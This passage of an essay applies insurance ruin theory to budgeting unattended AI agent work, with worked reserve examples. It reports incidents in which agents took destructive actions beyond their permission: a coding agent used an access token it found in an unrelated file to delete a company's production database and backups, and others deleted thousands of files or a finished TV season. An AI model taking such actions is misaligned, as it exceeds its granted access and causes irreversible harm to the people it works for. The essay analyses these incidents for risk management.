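# Probability of Ruin as a Framework for Setting AI Agent Autonomy Budgets

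## What does ruin theory calculate, and what would it mean for AI agents?

Ruin theory is the branch of insurance mathematics that calculates how likely repeated random losses are to exhaust a finite reserve. Actuaries developed it for insurance companies, which collect premiums at a steady rate and pay claims of unpredictable size at unpredictable times. Organizations that use AI agents face a similar problem. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by acting in other systems, such as by editing databases, sending messages or making payments. Most of its work goes well, but occasionally an error costs money. An organization that knew how often such errors happen and how much they cost could in principle calculate an autonomy budget, which is the amount of work it lets agents do before a person reviews it.

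On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations and payments for car-rental businesses. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent (the editor Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6) was doing routine work in a test environment when it hit a credential mismatch. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume held both the live database and the backups, and a single request deleted it all in nine seconds. The newest copy PocketOS could access was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers were arriving to collect cars, and the rental businesses had no record of their bookings.

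Railway kept separate disaster copies and had restored the database by Sunday, within 30 minutes of its chief executive making contact with the founder (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). PocketOS survived, and its founder told Leib he would keep using AI every day. But a firm that keeps using agents will have other incidents, and it needs some idea of how many it can absorb, and of what size.

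### The Cramér–Lundberg model

The Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg set out the basic model in his 1903 doctoral thesis. He studied the probability of ruin itself in a 1926 work, as Englund and Martin-Löf recount in *Lundberg, Ernest Filip Oskar*. Many scholars gave up on his notation, and Harald Cramér turned the work into a coherent theory in monographs of 1930 and 1955.

The model follows one quantity, the surplus:

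U(t) = u + ct − S(t)

Here u is the starting reserve, c is the money that comes in each year, and S(t) is total losses up to time t. The surplus climbs in a straight line between losses and drops by the size of each loss when it occurs.

All the randomness is in S(t) = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N(t), where N(t) is the number of losses up to time t and the X's are their sizes. The classical model makes N(t) a Poisson process with rate λ, which means that losses arrive at a constant average rate of λ a year and a loss yesterday doesn't change the chance of a loss today. The probability of exactly n losses in t years is e^(−λt)(λt)ⁿ/n!. If losses average five a year, there is less than a 1% chance of a year with none and about a 3% chance of a year with ten or more. The sizes are drawn independently from a single distribution with mean μ, and they don't depend on when the losses occur.

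Ruin occurs when the surplus U(t) first falls below zero. The probability that this ever happens, given a starting reserve u, is ψ(u), and most of ruin theory consists of ways to calculate or bound it. An organization that cares only about the next five years can calculate the probability of ruin within that period, which is never larger than ψ(u). Grigutis, Karbonskis and Šiaulys (2023), in *Ruin probability for renewal risk models with neutral net profit condition*, express ψ(u) as the probability that a running total ever exceeds u. The total adds each loss and subtracts the contributions received since the previous one. It needs checking only when a loss occurs, because contributions raise the surplus and so cannot cause ruin.

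Expected losses are λμ a year, and ruin is certain unless c exceeds that figure. If c is less than λμ, average losses approach λμ a year by the law of large numbers, so the surplus drifts downwards and a larger reserve only delays ruin. If c = λμ, the surplus has no drift, but ruin is still certain. Grigutis and colleagues give an argument for this that is simplest with one payment per period. They reduce the losses slightly, so that their mean falls just below the contributions. A known formula then gives the chance that a firm with no reserve survives for ever, which is roughly proportional to the reduction. The real losses are at least as large as the reduced ones, so the real chance of survival cannot be higher. As the reduction approaches zero, so does this upper limit, so the real chance must be zero. A further step extends the result to every starting reserve.

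So an organization has some chance of never being ruined only if c > λμ. Actuaries write c = (1 + θ)λμ, where θ, the safety loading, is the fraction by which contributions exceed expected losses.

A positive loading is no protection against a bad run. Take a small firm with a reserve of $50,000 that adds $10,000 a month. It has one incident every two months on average, at an average cost of $15,000, so it expects to lose $7,500 a month and pays in a third more than that. Suppose its first year begins like this:

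| End of month | Paid in so far | Loss | Surplus after the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| 2 | $20,000 | $35,000 | $15,000 |
| 3 | $30,000 | none | $25,000 |
| 4 | $40,000 | $40,000 | −$5,000 |

Ruin occurs in month 4. If the next eight months had passed without losses, the year's losses would have totalled $95,000, close to the expected $90,000 and well below the $120,000 that the firm planned to pay in, so the year would have looked ordinary from its annual total. Had the same three losses fallen in months 4, 8 and 12, the surplus would never have dropped below its starting $50,000. An annual average is the same for both years, but ψ(u) measures how often years like the first occur.

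### From insurance terms to agents

The translation is mostly direct.

| Insurance term | Symbol | Counterpart for an organization with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Initial surplus | u | Reserve: the loss it can absorb at the start |
| Premium income | c | Contribution: what it adds to the reserve each year |
| Claim | X | Damaging incident: an agent error that costs it money |
| Claims per year | λ | Tasks per year × chance of an incident per task |
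| Mean claim | μ | Mean damage per incident |
| Ruin | U(t) < 0 | Losses exceed the reserve plus all contributions so far |
| Accepted probability of ruin | ε | Tolerance |

If agents do n unattended tasks a year and each task has a small chance p of causing a damaging incident, then λ = pn. The Poisson assumption is reasonable as long as the tasks fail independently, because many independent trials with a small chance of failure produce almost exactly Poisson counts. The autonomy budget is the largest n for which ψ(u) stays at or below ε.

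An insurer that sells more policies collects more premiums, so its c grows along with its λ. But a firm with a fixed annual contribution gets no extra money when it gives its agents more tasks, so each added task reduces the safety loading.

Insurers who want to cover agents already use part of this model. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report whose contributors include insurers, brokers and AI researchers, gives the basic pricing formula as severity × probability × usage. In the symbols above that is μ × p × n, or λμ, the expected loss for the year. The expected loss is the right starting point for a premium, but a firm with $500,000 needs the rest of the model to calculate how likely it is to run out of money.

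Mathematicians have relaxed most of the classical assumptions. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Risk theory* lists versions with interest and inflation, non-Poisson arrivals, and very large claims. For agents, the original assumptions that the rate p is constant and that incidents are independent look especially doubtful. A new model or wider permissions can change p suddenly, and a single bad update can cause many incidents at once.

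### Tasks, hours or actions?

To count n, an organization needs a unit. Insurers commonly use company size or revenue, which Trout and colleagues call crude because a firm that occasionally runs a document-summarizing bot may have the same revenue as one with fleets of autonomous customer-service agents. They would rather measure usage directly, by counting calls to a model or the tokens it processes (the fragments of text it reads and writes). This is better than using revenue, but tokens measure how much text goes through the model, while damage depends on what the agent changes. For example, an agent can read log files all day without harming anyone, whereas the PocketOS deletion took one short request.

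Hours have the same weakness, though they appeal to managers, who already think of labour in hours. An hour of agent time can hold almost any number of consequential acts. *I broke something* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported on a coding agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, which an hourly budget would have recorded as about a thirty-fifth of an hour.

The single action is much closer to where damage happens. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) uses the "side-effect-bearing action" as its unit. An action qualifies if it changes something outside the agent that is named in a contract, such as a ledger, a database or a message to a third party, and if the agent cannot freely and instantly reverse the change on its own within agreed limits of time and cost. Reasoning and text generation do not count. A companion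 paper, *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026), sorts actions into seven classes: reading, adding data, modifying data, destroying data, small payments, large payments, and commitments to outside parties. Software placed between the agent and other systems prices each risky action and lets it through only if enough of a reserve budget remains.

Actions are not interchangeable either. When Chen ran the scheme in four settings, including database changes, refunds and airline bookings, the largest reserve needed to release half of the agents' authority was 22 times the smallest. A count of actions therefore means little until someone has priced them, and most organizations lack the means to price every action.

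People give agents work as tasks, so tasks are easy to count and cap, but they vary and are getting longer. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, or grows eightfold in a year. A budget of 25,000 tasks could therefore cover far more activity in December than in January. Context matters as much as length. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, point out that the same write action may be harmless for a read-only analyst, costly for a company that sells software, and catastrophic in financial operations. Their unit is an episode, which consists of one customer, one task, and the full log of what the agent did. In a simulated portfolio, a flat price per product made low-exposure customers overpay by $17,000 to $20,000 an episode, while financial deployments underpaid by up to $55,000.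 The dollar amounts depend on the simulation's assumptions, but the mechanism is general, and a firm can make the same mistake internally. An overall rate of one incident per 10,000 tasks might be an average of one in 100,000 for drafting documents and one in 1,000 for migrating databases. If the mix shifts towards migrations, that overall rate will be too low.

Xu and colleagues' remedy is to attach insurance to a "defined role", which fixes the kind of task and the agent's permissions, so past records are comparable. That seems right for autonomy budgets too. The task is a workable unit for a yearly limit if the organization counts tasks separately for each role and re-estimates the rate whenever the role changes.

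### What counts as damage, and who pays in

Trout and colleagues separate two kinds of loss an agent can cause. First-party losses fall on the organization's own systems, data, operations or reputation. Liability arises when the agent harms somebody else, who then sues. The PocketOS case involved some first-party losses and perhaps the beginnings of liability. Crane spent the Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, expected the billing records to take weeks to untangle, and contacted lawyers. He gave no dollar figure. In the ruin calculation, the damage would be the total eventual cost to PocketOS, which is much less than if Railway had kept no copies.

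The morning's chaos at the rental counters did real harm, but it counts against PocketOS's reserve only to the extent that those customers claim compensation, demand refunds or leave. An insurer's figure for the same incident would be smaller than the firm's, because the "claimable loss" that Xu and colleagues calculate is what remains after a deductible, a policy limit, the customer's own share and a discount for uncertain attribution. The firm has to bear everything those terms leave out, so a firm that uses an insurer's loss figures will underestimate X.

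An insurer collects contributions from policyholders, but a firm has to fund them from its own budget, most naturally from what the agents save. Xu and colleagues state that automation is worthwhile only if its expected benefit exceeds the insurance premium, the cost of controls and the risk that remains. A firm without insurance can substitute its own contribution for the premium. If the agents do not save enough to fund c, the firm should recognize that it is paying for their mistakes out of other income.

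### Cash, backups and trust

Only some of the many things people loosely call a cushion against agent errors behave like u in the equation.

Cash does. A dollar of it absorbs a dollar of any loss, and it adds up with other dollars.

Backups reduce the damage from some incidents but not others, so they belong in the distribution of damage, where they lower μ, and should not be added to u. They are also less certain than they look, and none of the Railway customers described here could have known beforehand what their backups were worth. On 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer lost a volume. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that deletion through that same programming interface was immediate and permanent. PocketOS then got its data back from disaster copies. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database.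 Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the user interface. A later customer, who had accidentally dropped the data inside a database but left the volume intact, asked for the same rescue. The reply in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* was that these were "two very different scenarios", because Railway's safeguards covered the deletion of a volume. Sometimes backups are worth nothing. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season, and months of work were lost.

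Insurance is closer to cash, provided it pays. In *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, Salangsang (2026) warns that cyber policies are generally written with an intruder in mind, so they may not cover a loss caused when a firm's own agent deletes records using valid credentials. Even if the loss is covered, a policy with a $5 million limit might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim. Salangsang, a company co-founder, was writing an opinion piece about policy wording and did not measure how often insurers refuse claims. Still, a firm would be unwise to add its policy's full limit to u.

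Customer trust is the hardest to fit into the model. Some PocketOS customers had subscribed for five years and others for less than 90 days, and presumably the two groups would forgive different amounts. Trust does not recover at a steady rate, cannot be spent on lawyers, and may fall further after a second incident than after the first. The best an organization can do within the model is to include expected lost revenue in the damage figure for each incident. That captures the average loss tolerably well but not the way repeated incidents make each other worse.

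### Ruin need not mean bankruptcy

Ruin means insolvency for an insurer with no other money, but for many organizations with agents it would mean something milder, such as exceeding an internal limit. A company worth $20 million might set aside $500,000 for agent errors. If losses exceeded that sum, its managers would presumably stop the agents, find out what happened and decide whether to refill the fund. The mathematics is the same in both cases, because ψ(u) is only the probability of crossing a threshold.

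Actuaries have models in which a firm's surplus can fall below zero without immediately bankrupting it. *Ruin probabilities in the Cramér-Lundberg model with temporarily negative capital* (2019) covers a family of these models, in which the surplus may stay negative for a fixed or random time before ruin follows. Because the surplus must fall below zero first, ruin in this modified sense is never more likely than ruin in the classical sense, which occurs as soon as the surplus is negative. The probability that agent losses exceed a firm's loss limit is therefore an upper bound on the probability that they bankrupt it, as long as the limit is no higher than the firm's actual worth.

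The distinction matters most when a firm sets its tolerance. Capping the chance of breaking an internal limit at 1% may be stricter than most firms need, while a 1% chance that agents destroy the company is much harder to accept. A figure of 1% therefore defines a tolerance only if the firm also specifies which event it refers to.

### How long does "unattended" last?

Agent work is unattended if its actions take effect before anyone has reviewed them. By that definition, the PocketOS agent's work would still have been unattended if a person had been watching it live, because nobody reads, understands and stops a request within nine seconds. A complete definition would also include how long the action goes unnoticed afterwards.

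The PocketOS case shows why. Crane contacted Railway's management within ten minutes of the deletion. At the time, as Abdelwahab explains, a volume deleted through Railway's dashboard stayed recoverable for 48 hours, but a deletion through the programming interface took effect at once. A 48-hour window would have limited the incident to perhaps an hour's interruption, but without one, even a response within ten seconds would not have helped. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface. This doesn't change how often agents make bad deletions, but it reduces the damage for any customer who notices within two days.

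Other errors have no single point of no return, and their damage accumulates. Suppose a fault makes an agent send 20 duplicate payments of $200 every hour. If somebody notices after an hour, the incident costs $4,000. If it begins on a Friday evening and runs for 60 hours, it costs $240,000. Either way, it counts as one incident. Trout and colleagues say the first job of incident response is to contain damage before it compounds, and they expect this to require technical staff who can isolate an agent or roll back a system.

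Detection time therefore helps determine the distribution of X. A firm that moves from daily to weekly checks raises its mean damage, perhaps by a lot, even if its agents do the same number of tasks with the same error rate. A complete budget therefore includes a detection time as well as a number of tasks, such as "25,000 unattended tasks a year, with errors found within a day."

### A firm with $500,000

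The following figures for a hypothetical firm are illustrative round numbers. They could not be based on loss records because, as Xu and colleagues note, closed claim histories for AI agents do not yet exist.

- Incident rate: one damaging incident per 10,000 unattended tasks
- Mean damage: $20,000 per incident
- Reserve: $500,000, in cash
- Contributions: $100,000 a year
- Tolerance: a 1% probability that ruin ever happens

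Each unattended task carries an expected loss of $20,000 ÷ 10,000, or $2. If it costs more than $2 of somebody's time to check a task, then on average the firm does better to leave it unchecked, and at any ordinary wage $2 buys only a few minutes. This is why expected value alone pushes firms towards a great deal of autonomy. The number of tasks then determines the rest:

| Tasks per year | Expected incidents | Expected losses | Safety loading θ |
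|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | $20,000 | 4 |
| 25,000 | 2.5 | $50,000 | 1 |
| 40,000 | 4 | $80,000 | 0.25 |
| 50,000 | 5 | $100,000 | 0 |
| 60,000 | 6 | $120,000 | negative |

At 50,000 tasks a year, expected losses equal contributions. At or above that volume, ruin is eventually certain however large the reserve, though it may take a long time. At 60,000 tasks, for example, the firm loses $20,000 a year on average, and at that rate a $500,000 reserve lasts 25 years. A firm that wants to keep its probability of ruin at 1% must stay some distance below 50,000 tasks.

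How far below depends on how damage spreads around its $20,000 mean, which the list leaves out. If the firm allows 25,000 tasks a year and every incident costs exactly $20,000, ruin requires losses to exceed contributions by more than 25 incidents' worth, and the chance of that ever happening is less than one in a trillion. If instead one incident in 100 costs $2 million and the rest cost next to nothing, the mean is still $20,000, and the number of tasks, the incident rate and the reserve are unchanged. A $2 million incident comes once in 40 years on average, but the firm needs 15 years of contributions on top of its reserve before it can survive one, and the chance that one arrives sooner is about 31%. The budget may therefore depend more on whether real damage is light-tailed (very large losses are at least exponentially rare) or heavy-tailed (very large losses are more common than that)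 than on any figure on the list.

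## How much unattended work can a reserve support if damages are light-tailed?

If damages are light-tailed, the firm with $500,000 can let its agents do about 40,800 unattended tasks a year, compared with 50,000 at break-even. That figure assumes losses follow an exponential distribution, the standard light-tailed example. The chance that an incident costs more than x is e^(−x/μ), where μ is the mean cost per incident. With a mean of $20,000, about 8% of incidents cost more than $50,000, and one in 148 costs more than $100,000. Only one in about 72 billion would use up the reserve by itself.

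Actuaries calculate a probability of ruin using the loss distribution's moment generating function, m(r) = E[e^(rX)], which is the average of e^(rX) over all possible loss sizes X. The number r sets how much extra weight large losses get. If r is 1/100,000 per dollar, a $20,000 loss counts as 1.22, a $200,000 loss as 7.4, and a $1 million loss as about 22,000. The average is finite for small enough positive r if damages are light-tailed, and infinite for every positive r if they are heavy-tailed. For exponential losses with mean μ, m(r) = 1/(1 − μr) when r is below 1/μ.

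### Lundberg's inequality

The adjustment coefficient R is the positive number that solves

λ(m(R) − 1) = cR

Lundberg's inequality then puts a ceiling on the probability of ruin:

ψ(u) ≤ e^(−Ru)

The actuary Hans Gerber published the short proof below in 1973, and *Finite time ruin probabilities and martingales* (Grandell, 1991) gives a full account of it. The proof uses a martingale, a quantity whose expected future value always equals its present value, like a player's money in a fair game.

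We define the firm's danger score as e^(−rU(t)), where U(t) is its surplus. The score is close to 0 when the surplus is large, 1 when the surplus is zero, and above 1 after ruin. Contributions raise the surplus, so they shrink the score at a steady proportional rate of cr a year. Incidents lower the surplus, and a loss of X multiplies the score by e^(rX), which averages m(r). With λ incidents a year, they raise the expected score at a proportional rate of λ(m(r) − 1) a year.

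When r = R, the two rates are equal and the score is a fair game, meaning its expected value stays constant. The firm running 40,000 tasks a year has four expected incidents, a safety loading θ of 0.25 and an R of 1/100,000 per dollar. Its annual contributions of $100,000 shrink the score at a rate of 100% a year. Each incident multiplies the score by 1.25 on average, so four expected incidents a year increase it at a rate of 4 × 25% = 100%, which offsets the shrinkage.

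Such an R exists because λ(m(r) − 1) starts with slope λμ, which is less than c if the loading is positive, and curves upwards. It therefore lies below the line cr for small positive r and, for exponential losses and most other light-tailed ones, later crosses it exactly once.

Nobody can gain an advantage in a fair game by choosing when to stop. If the game stops at ruin or after t years, whichever comes first, the expected score at that point therefore still equals the starting score, e^(−Ru). Lemvig (2023) completes the proof in the lecture notes *Stochastic Processes in Non-Life Insurance* by dropping terms. The score is above 1 if ruin occurred and positive otherwise, so the expected score is at least as large as the probability of ruin within t years. That probability therefore cannot exceed e^(−Ru). This holds for every t, which proves the inequality.

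R determines how quickly the ceiling on the probability of ruin falls as the reserve grows. For this firm, each extra $100,000 divides the ceiling by e, or about 2.7, and each extra $230,000 divides it by about ten.

### The exact answer for exponential losses

The proof gives away something at one point: it counts the score at ruin as 1, when the last loss has actually pushed the surplus below zero and the score above 1. For exponential losses one can work out exactly how much this matters. The exponential distribution has no memory, so if a loss is big enough to wipe out the remaining surplus, the excess is itself exponential with mean μ. The average score at ruin is then m(R), which works out as 1 + θ. Firms that are never ruined contribute nothing in the long run, because their surplus grows without limit and their score goes to zero. Hence e^(−Ru) = (1 + θ)ψ(u), or

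ψ(u) = (1/(1 + θ)) e^(−Ru), where R = θ/(μ(1 + θ))

At 25,000 tasks a year, the firm's probability of ever being ruined is about one in 540,000. At 40,000 tasks it is 0.54%, at 45,000 it is 7.4%, and at 48,000 it is 35%. The probability rises steeply near break-even, where increasing the work by one eighth, from 40,000 to 45,000 tasks, multiplies it by about 14. An incident rate one eighth higher than the firm believed would have the same effect.

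### Why volume can cancel out

Those figures hold contributions at $100,000 a year. Suppose instead that the firm sets aside $2.50 for every task, perhaps from what the agent saves. Each task has an expected loss of $2, so θ is 0.25 whatever the volume. Substituting c = (1 + θ)λμ into the equation for R gives

m(R) = 1 + (1 + θ)μR

and λ has disappeared. Yuyu Chen (2026) notes this in the lecture handout *M8 Ruin Models*. The lifetime probability of ruin is 0.8e^(−5), or about 0.54%, whether the agents do 40,000 tasks a year or 40 million.

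The probability that a firm is eventually ruined doesn't depend on how much work it does each year, even though more work means more incidents. Grandell explains this by counting time in tasks instead of years. Measured this way, a busy firm and a quiet one have the same average number of incidents per 10,000 tasks and the same income between incidents. The busy firm just gets through those tasks faster. Grandell also gives a formula for the average time to ruin among the firms that are ruined. In this example it is 840,000 tasks, which takes 21 years at 40,000 tasks a year and 10.5 years at 80,000.

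If a firm pays into its reserve for each task, a lifetime tolerance for ruin sets a minimum contribution per task but doesn't limit the number of tasks. By Lundberg's inequality, $2.45 a task is enough to keep the probability of ruin under 1% with a $500,000 reserve, however many tasks the firm runs. A volume limit has to come from either contributions that stay fixed as the work grows or a deadline by which the firm will review its reserve.

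### The budget when contributions are fixed

Many firms will have fixed contributions, because a department gets a yearly sum for agent errors and has to live with it. The firm wants e^(−Ru) to be no larger than its tolerance ε, so R must be at least

r = ln(1/ε)/u

Every added task lowers R. The largest acceptable volume is the one at which R has fallen exactly to r, and putting r into the equation for R gives

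λ ≤ cr/(m(r) − 1)

The autonomy budget, in tasks, is λ divided by p, the chance of an incident per task. Bühlmann's *Premium calculation from top down* starts from the same tolerance and reserve and solves for the premium an insurer must charge on a given set of risks. The calculation here instead takes the money as given and solves for the amount of risk.

For exponential losses the formula shortens to λ ≤ c(1/μ − r). With a tolerance of 1% and a $500,000 reserve, r is 4.605/500,000, or 0.00000921 per dollar. The limit is 100,000 × (0.00005 − 0.00000921), which is 4.08 incidents a year, or about 40,800 tasks. The same calculation for other reserves and tolerances, with contributions still at $100,000, gives these budgets in tasks per year:

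| Reserve | 5% tolerance | 1% tolerance | 0.1% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 20,000 | 3,900 | none |
| $250,000 | 38,000 | 31,600 | 22,400 |
| $500,000 | 44,000 | 40,800 | 36,200 |
| $1,000,000 | 47,000 | 45,400 | 43,100 |

The share of the break-even volume that the firm can use is 1 − μ ln(1/ε)/u, so the effect of a reserve depends on how many average losses it could cover. At a 1% tolerance, a reserve worth 25 average losses supports 82% of break-even, and one worth 50 supports 91%. Larger reserves add little more. Doubling the reserve from $500,000 to $1 million adds only 4,600 tasks a year, the same increase the firm would get by raising its contributions by about $11,300 a year. A firm with a decent reserve that wants more autonomy should usually spend on contributions or on making incidents rarer.

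The top row of the table is too strict because Lundberg's inequality gives an upper bound on the probability of ruin, and for small reserves that bound is well above the true probability. Under the exact formula, a $100,000 reserve with a 1% tolerance supports 15,600 tasks, four times the number in the table. At $500,000 the difference is minor (41,200 tasks against 40,800).

The shape of the loss distribution matters more than this slack, even among light-tailed distributions with the same $20,000 mean. If every incident costs exactly $20,000, the general formula gives a budget of 45,500 tasks. If instead four fifths of incidents come from an exponential distribution with a mean of $10,000 and the rest from one with a mean of $60,000, the budget drops to 28,100 tasks.

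A firm that knows only the mean and spread of its losses can estimate its budget with an approximation Bühlmann uses for premiums, which rearranges to λ ≤ c/(μ + rE[X²]/2), where E[X²] is the average squared loss. This always overstates the budget because it leaves out the part of m(r) that comes from the largest losses. The error is small for fixed losses (45,800 tasks instead of 45,500). For the mixture, the approximation gives 36,500 tasks instead of 28,100, so a firm that used it would run 30% more tasks than its tolerance permits.

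### Charging each role its own price

So far we have assumed that every task carries the same risk. Lundberg's inequality holds in a wide range of models, but *Insurance risk models in a heterogeneous time-dependent population* (2026) shows that it can fail when the insured population is both varied and changing. A firm whose agents moved from drafting documents to migrating databases would have a similarly varied and changing mix of tasks, and its old R would no longer describe the risk.

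There is a neat way round this in Gerber (1974), *On additive premium calculation principles*. An insurer that prices every risk by one exponential formula, with the same constant throughout, keeps its adjustment coefficient equal to that constant whatever risks it takes on. For agents, the charge for one task in a given role is

p(m(r) − 1)/r

where p and m(r) belong to that role and r comes from the firm's reserve and tolerance, as before. As long as contributions cover these charges as the work is done, the danger score remains a fair game when the mix changes.

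The incident rates used earlier were one in 100,000 for drafting and one in 1,000 for migration. If losses are exponential with means of $5,000 and $50,000 respectively, the expected loss per task is 5 cents for drafting and $50 for migration, and the charges are 5.2 cents and $92.68. Drafting needs a loading of only 5%, while migration needs 85%, because a migration incident could seriously damage a $500,000 reserve.

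With $100,000 a year, the firm could pay for about 1,080 migrations, 40,800 of the running example's ordinary tasks at $2.45 each, 1.9 million drafts, or any combination whose charges total $100,000. This is probably the most usable form of the light-tailed result, since managers already know how to work with a budget and a price list. It requires estimating p and the loss distribution for each role, which is hard for a firm with few incidents on record.

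### Budgets that last until the next review

A lifetime probability of ruin assumes that the agents run forever with the same error rate and the same kinds of damage. Yuyu Chen notes that no insurer lasts forever, so the probability of ruin within a finite time is more practical, although the lifetime figure is easier to calculate. This applies even more to AI agents, because ruin takes 21 years on average in the example, and hardly anyone would expect this year's incident rate to hold that long.

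The martingale proof needs only a small change to deal with a deadline. Choose a value of r larger than R. The danger score is no longer a fair game and tends to grow, but by a deadline t it can have grown only by a known factor, and in exchange it starts from a lower value, e^(−ru). Picking the best r gives what Grandell calls the time-dependent Lundberg inequality. For exponential losses it simplifies to

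probability of ruin by time t ≤ e^(−(√A − √B)²)

Here A = (u + ct)/μ is the total money available by the deadline divided by the average loss, and B = λt is the expected number of incidents by then. The formula applies to deadlines up to a cutoff, which is about 22 years for a firm at the 40,800-task limit. For longer deadlines, the lifetime bound is better.

The simplest case is a firm that will review its reserve after N tasks and assumes no contributions before then. The $500,000 reserve equals 25 average losses, so A = 25. Keeping the bound at 1% allows 8.1 expected incidents, or N = 81,500 tasks. The calculation is the same whether the tasks take a year or a weekend. The bound is cautious here too, since calculating the distribution of total losses directly gives about 117,000 tasks. Grandell found similar gaps when he compared the bounds with exact values. In one case, with a reserve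 of ten average claims and ten claims expected before the deadline, the bound was 14.8% and the true probability was 3.7%.

If contributions of $100,000 a year do arrive, the yearly budget depends on how far away the deadline is:

| Years covered by the 1% tolerance | Tasks per year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 111,000 |
| 3 | 58,200 |
| 5 | 48,500 |
| 10 | 42,400 |
| No deadline | 40,800 |

The one-year budget of 111,000 tasks is correct even though it is more than twice the break-even volume, because a firm with $500,000 in reserve can afford to lose money for a year. Expected losses are $222,000 against contributions of $100,000, so the surplus ends the year at $378,000 on average. Starting from that balance, the second-year budget is 75,200 tasks, and the budget will usually keep falling. If the firm tops the reserve up to $500,000 each year, its true contributions average $222,000 a year, and its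 accounts should say so. If it renews the 111,000 tasks every year regardless of the balance, it will eventually be ruined.

Bühlmann considers an insurer that has grown its capital from 81.71 units to 105.30. Its business then doubles, which raises the capital it needs to 115.56. If the insurer counted all its current capital toward this requirement, it would add only 10.26. Bühlmann argues that it should add 33.85, the difference between the new requirement and the original investment, because the accumulated surplus was part of what made the original probability of ruin so low. Using that surplus to support new business is a hidden dividend. A firm that allows more unattended work because it has had a quiet year does much the same thing. Even if it doesn't do this, accepting a new 1% chance of ruin each year gives it a nearly 10% chance of ruin over ten years.

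A finite horizon is the better model when somebody will re-estimate the incident rate on a known date and has the power to refill the reserve or cut the number of tasks. The horizon should then be no longer than the period for which the firm trusts its estimate, which may be a few months for a frequently updated agent. If the limit is likely to be written into a policy and forgotten, the lifetime budget is safer. A sensible compromise is to calculate the finite-horizon budget and also stay below break-even, unless the firm has chosen to run down its reserve.

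### What a ruinous run looks like

Ruin develops slowly when claims are light-tailed. Griffin and Maller (2011), in *Path decomposition of ruinous behavior for a general Lévy insurance risk process*, describe the typical path to ruin from a large reserve, in which small claims build up so that the surplus behaves as if its average drift had reversed. With heavy-tailed claims, the surplus looks normal until one enormous claim causes ruin. Zwart, in the lecture slides *Heavy tails*, calls the light-tailed pattern a conspiracy and the heavy-tailed one a catastrophe.

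Modest increases in both the frequency and the size of incidents can be enough to cause ruin. At 40,000 tasks a year, the firm expects four incidents a year, averaging $20,000 each. In the rare cases that end in ruin, it typically has five a year, averaging $25,000 each. Losses are then $125,000 a year against contributions of $100,000, so the reserve shrinks by $25,000 a year and runs out after about 20 years and roughly 100 incidents, none of which has to be unusually large.

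No single year in that run would cause alarm, because more than a third of normal years have five or more incidents. The warning sign is the shrinking reserve. A firm that starts with $500,000 has only a 6.6% chance of its reserve ever falling below $250,000, and about 8% of the firms that fall that far go on to ruin if they change nothing. A halved reserve is therefore unusual enough to deserve attention, and it usually comes early enough to act on. At $250,000, the budget for a 1% tolerance is 31,600 tasks, and the firm could restore its margin by cutting its agents' work by about a fifth.

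The warning time depends on task volume. If the firm pays $2.50 a task and runs 4 million tasks a year, its lifetime probability of ruin is still 0.54%, but ruin, when it occurs, takes an average of 840,000 tasks, which the firm now completes in 11 weeks. A quarterly balance check could miss the whole decline. The firm would do better to schedule checks by number of tasks, for instance every 40,000, or about twice a week at that volume.

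## What changes if damages are heavy-tailed?

If damages are heavy-tailed, the firm with $500,000 has to allow its agents much less unattended work. At the same 1% tolerance, its budget falls from 40,800 tasks a year to about 21,000 for a moderately heavy tail and to 3,300 for a very heavy one. The mean loss is $20,000 in every case, but with a heavy tail a single incident can exhaust the reserve.

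### Power laws, lognormals and where they might come from

The simplest heavy-tailed losses follow a power law, which means that the chance of a loss above x is roughly proportional to x^(−α) when x is large. The exponent α is the tail index. Doubling x divides the chance by 2^α, so a lower α means a heavier tail. The calculations below use the Lomax distribution, a version of the Pareto distribution that starts at zero:

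P(X > x) = (κ/(x + κ))^α

The mean damage is κ/(α − 1) if α is above 1, so a mean of $20,000 requires κ = $30,000 when α = 2.5 and κ = $10,000 when α = 1.5.

| | Exponential | Lomax, α = 2.5 | Lomax, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Median loss | $13,900 | $9,600 | $5,900 |
| Chance of a loss above $100,000 | 1 in 148 | 1 in 39 | 1 in 36 |
| Chance of a loss above $500,000 | 1 in 72 billion | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 364 |

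The typical incident is cheaper when the tail is heavier, so agents with heavy-tailed damage may look safer from day to day. The two Lomax columns barely differ at $100,000, so a firm whose worst incident so far cost that much could hardly tell which of the two distributions its damages follow, although one budget is six times the other.

The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss is normally distributed, has a tail that eventually falls faster than any power law but more slowly than any exponential. *Ruin Probabilities for Risk Process in a Regime Switching Environment* (2021) uses it for car insurance claims.

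A product of light-tailed variables can be heavy-tailed. For example, the product of two independent exponential variables is heavy-tailed (Foss, Korshunov and Zachary, 2013, *An Introduction to Heavy-Tailed and Subexponential Distributions*). The cost of many agent errors is also a product. A fault that sends duplicate payments costs the loss per hour times the number of hours before anyone notices, and a faulty database edit costs the number of records affected times the cost of repairing each. If both factors were independent and exponential, the damage would be heavy-tailed even though neither factor would look alarming alone.

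### One loss dominates the total

Most results about heavy-tailed losses need a slightly stronger property. A distribution of losses is subexponential if, for two independent losses X₁ and X₂,

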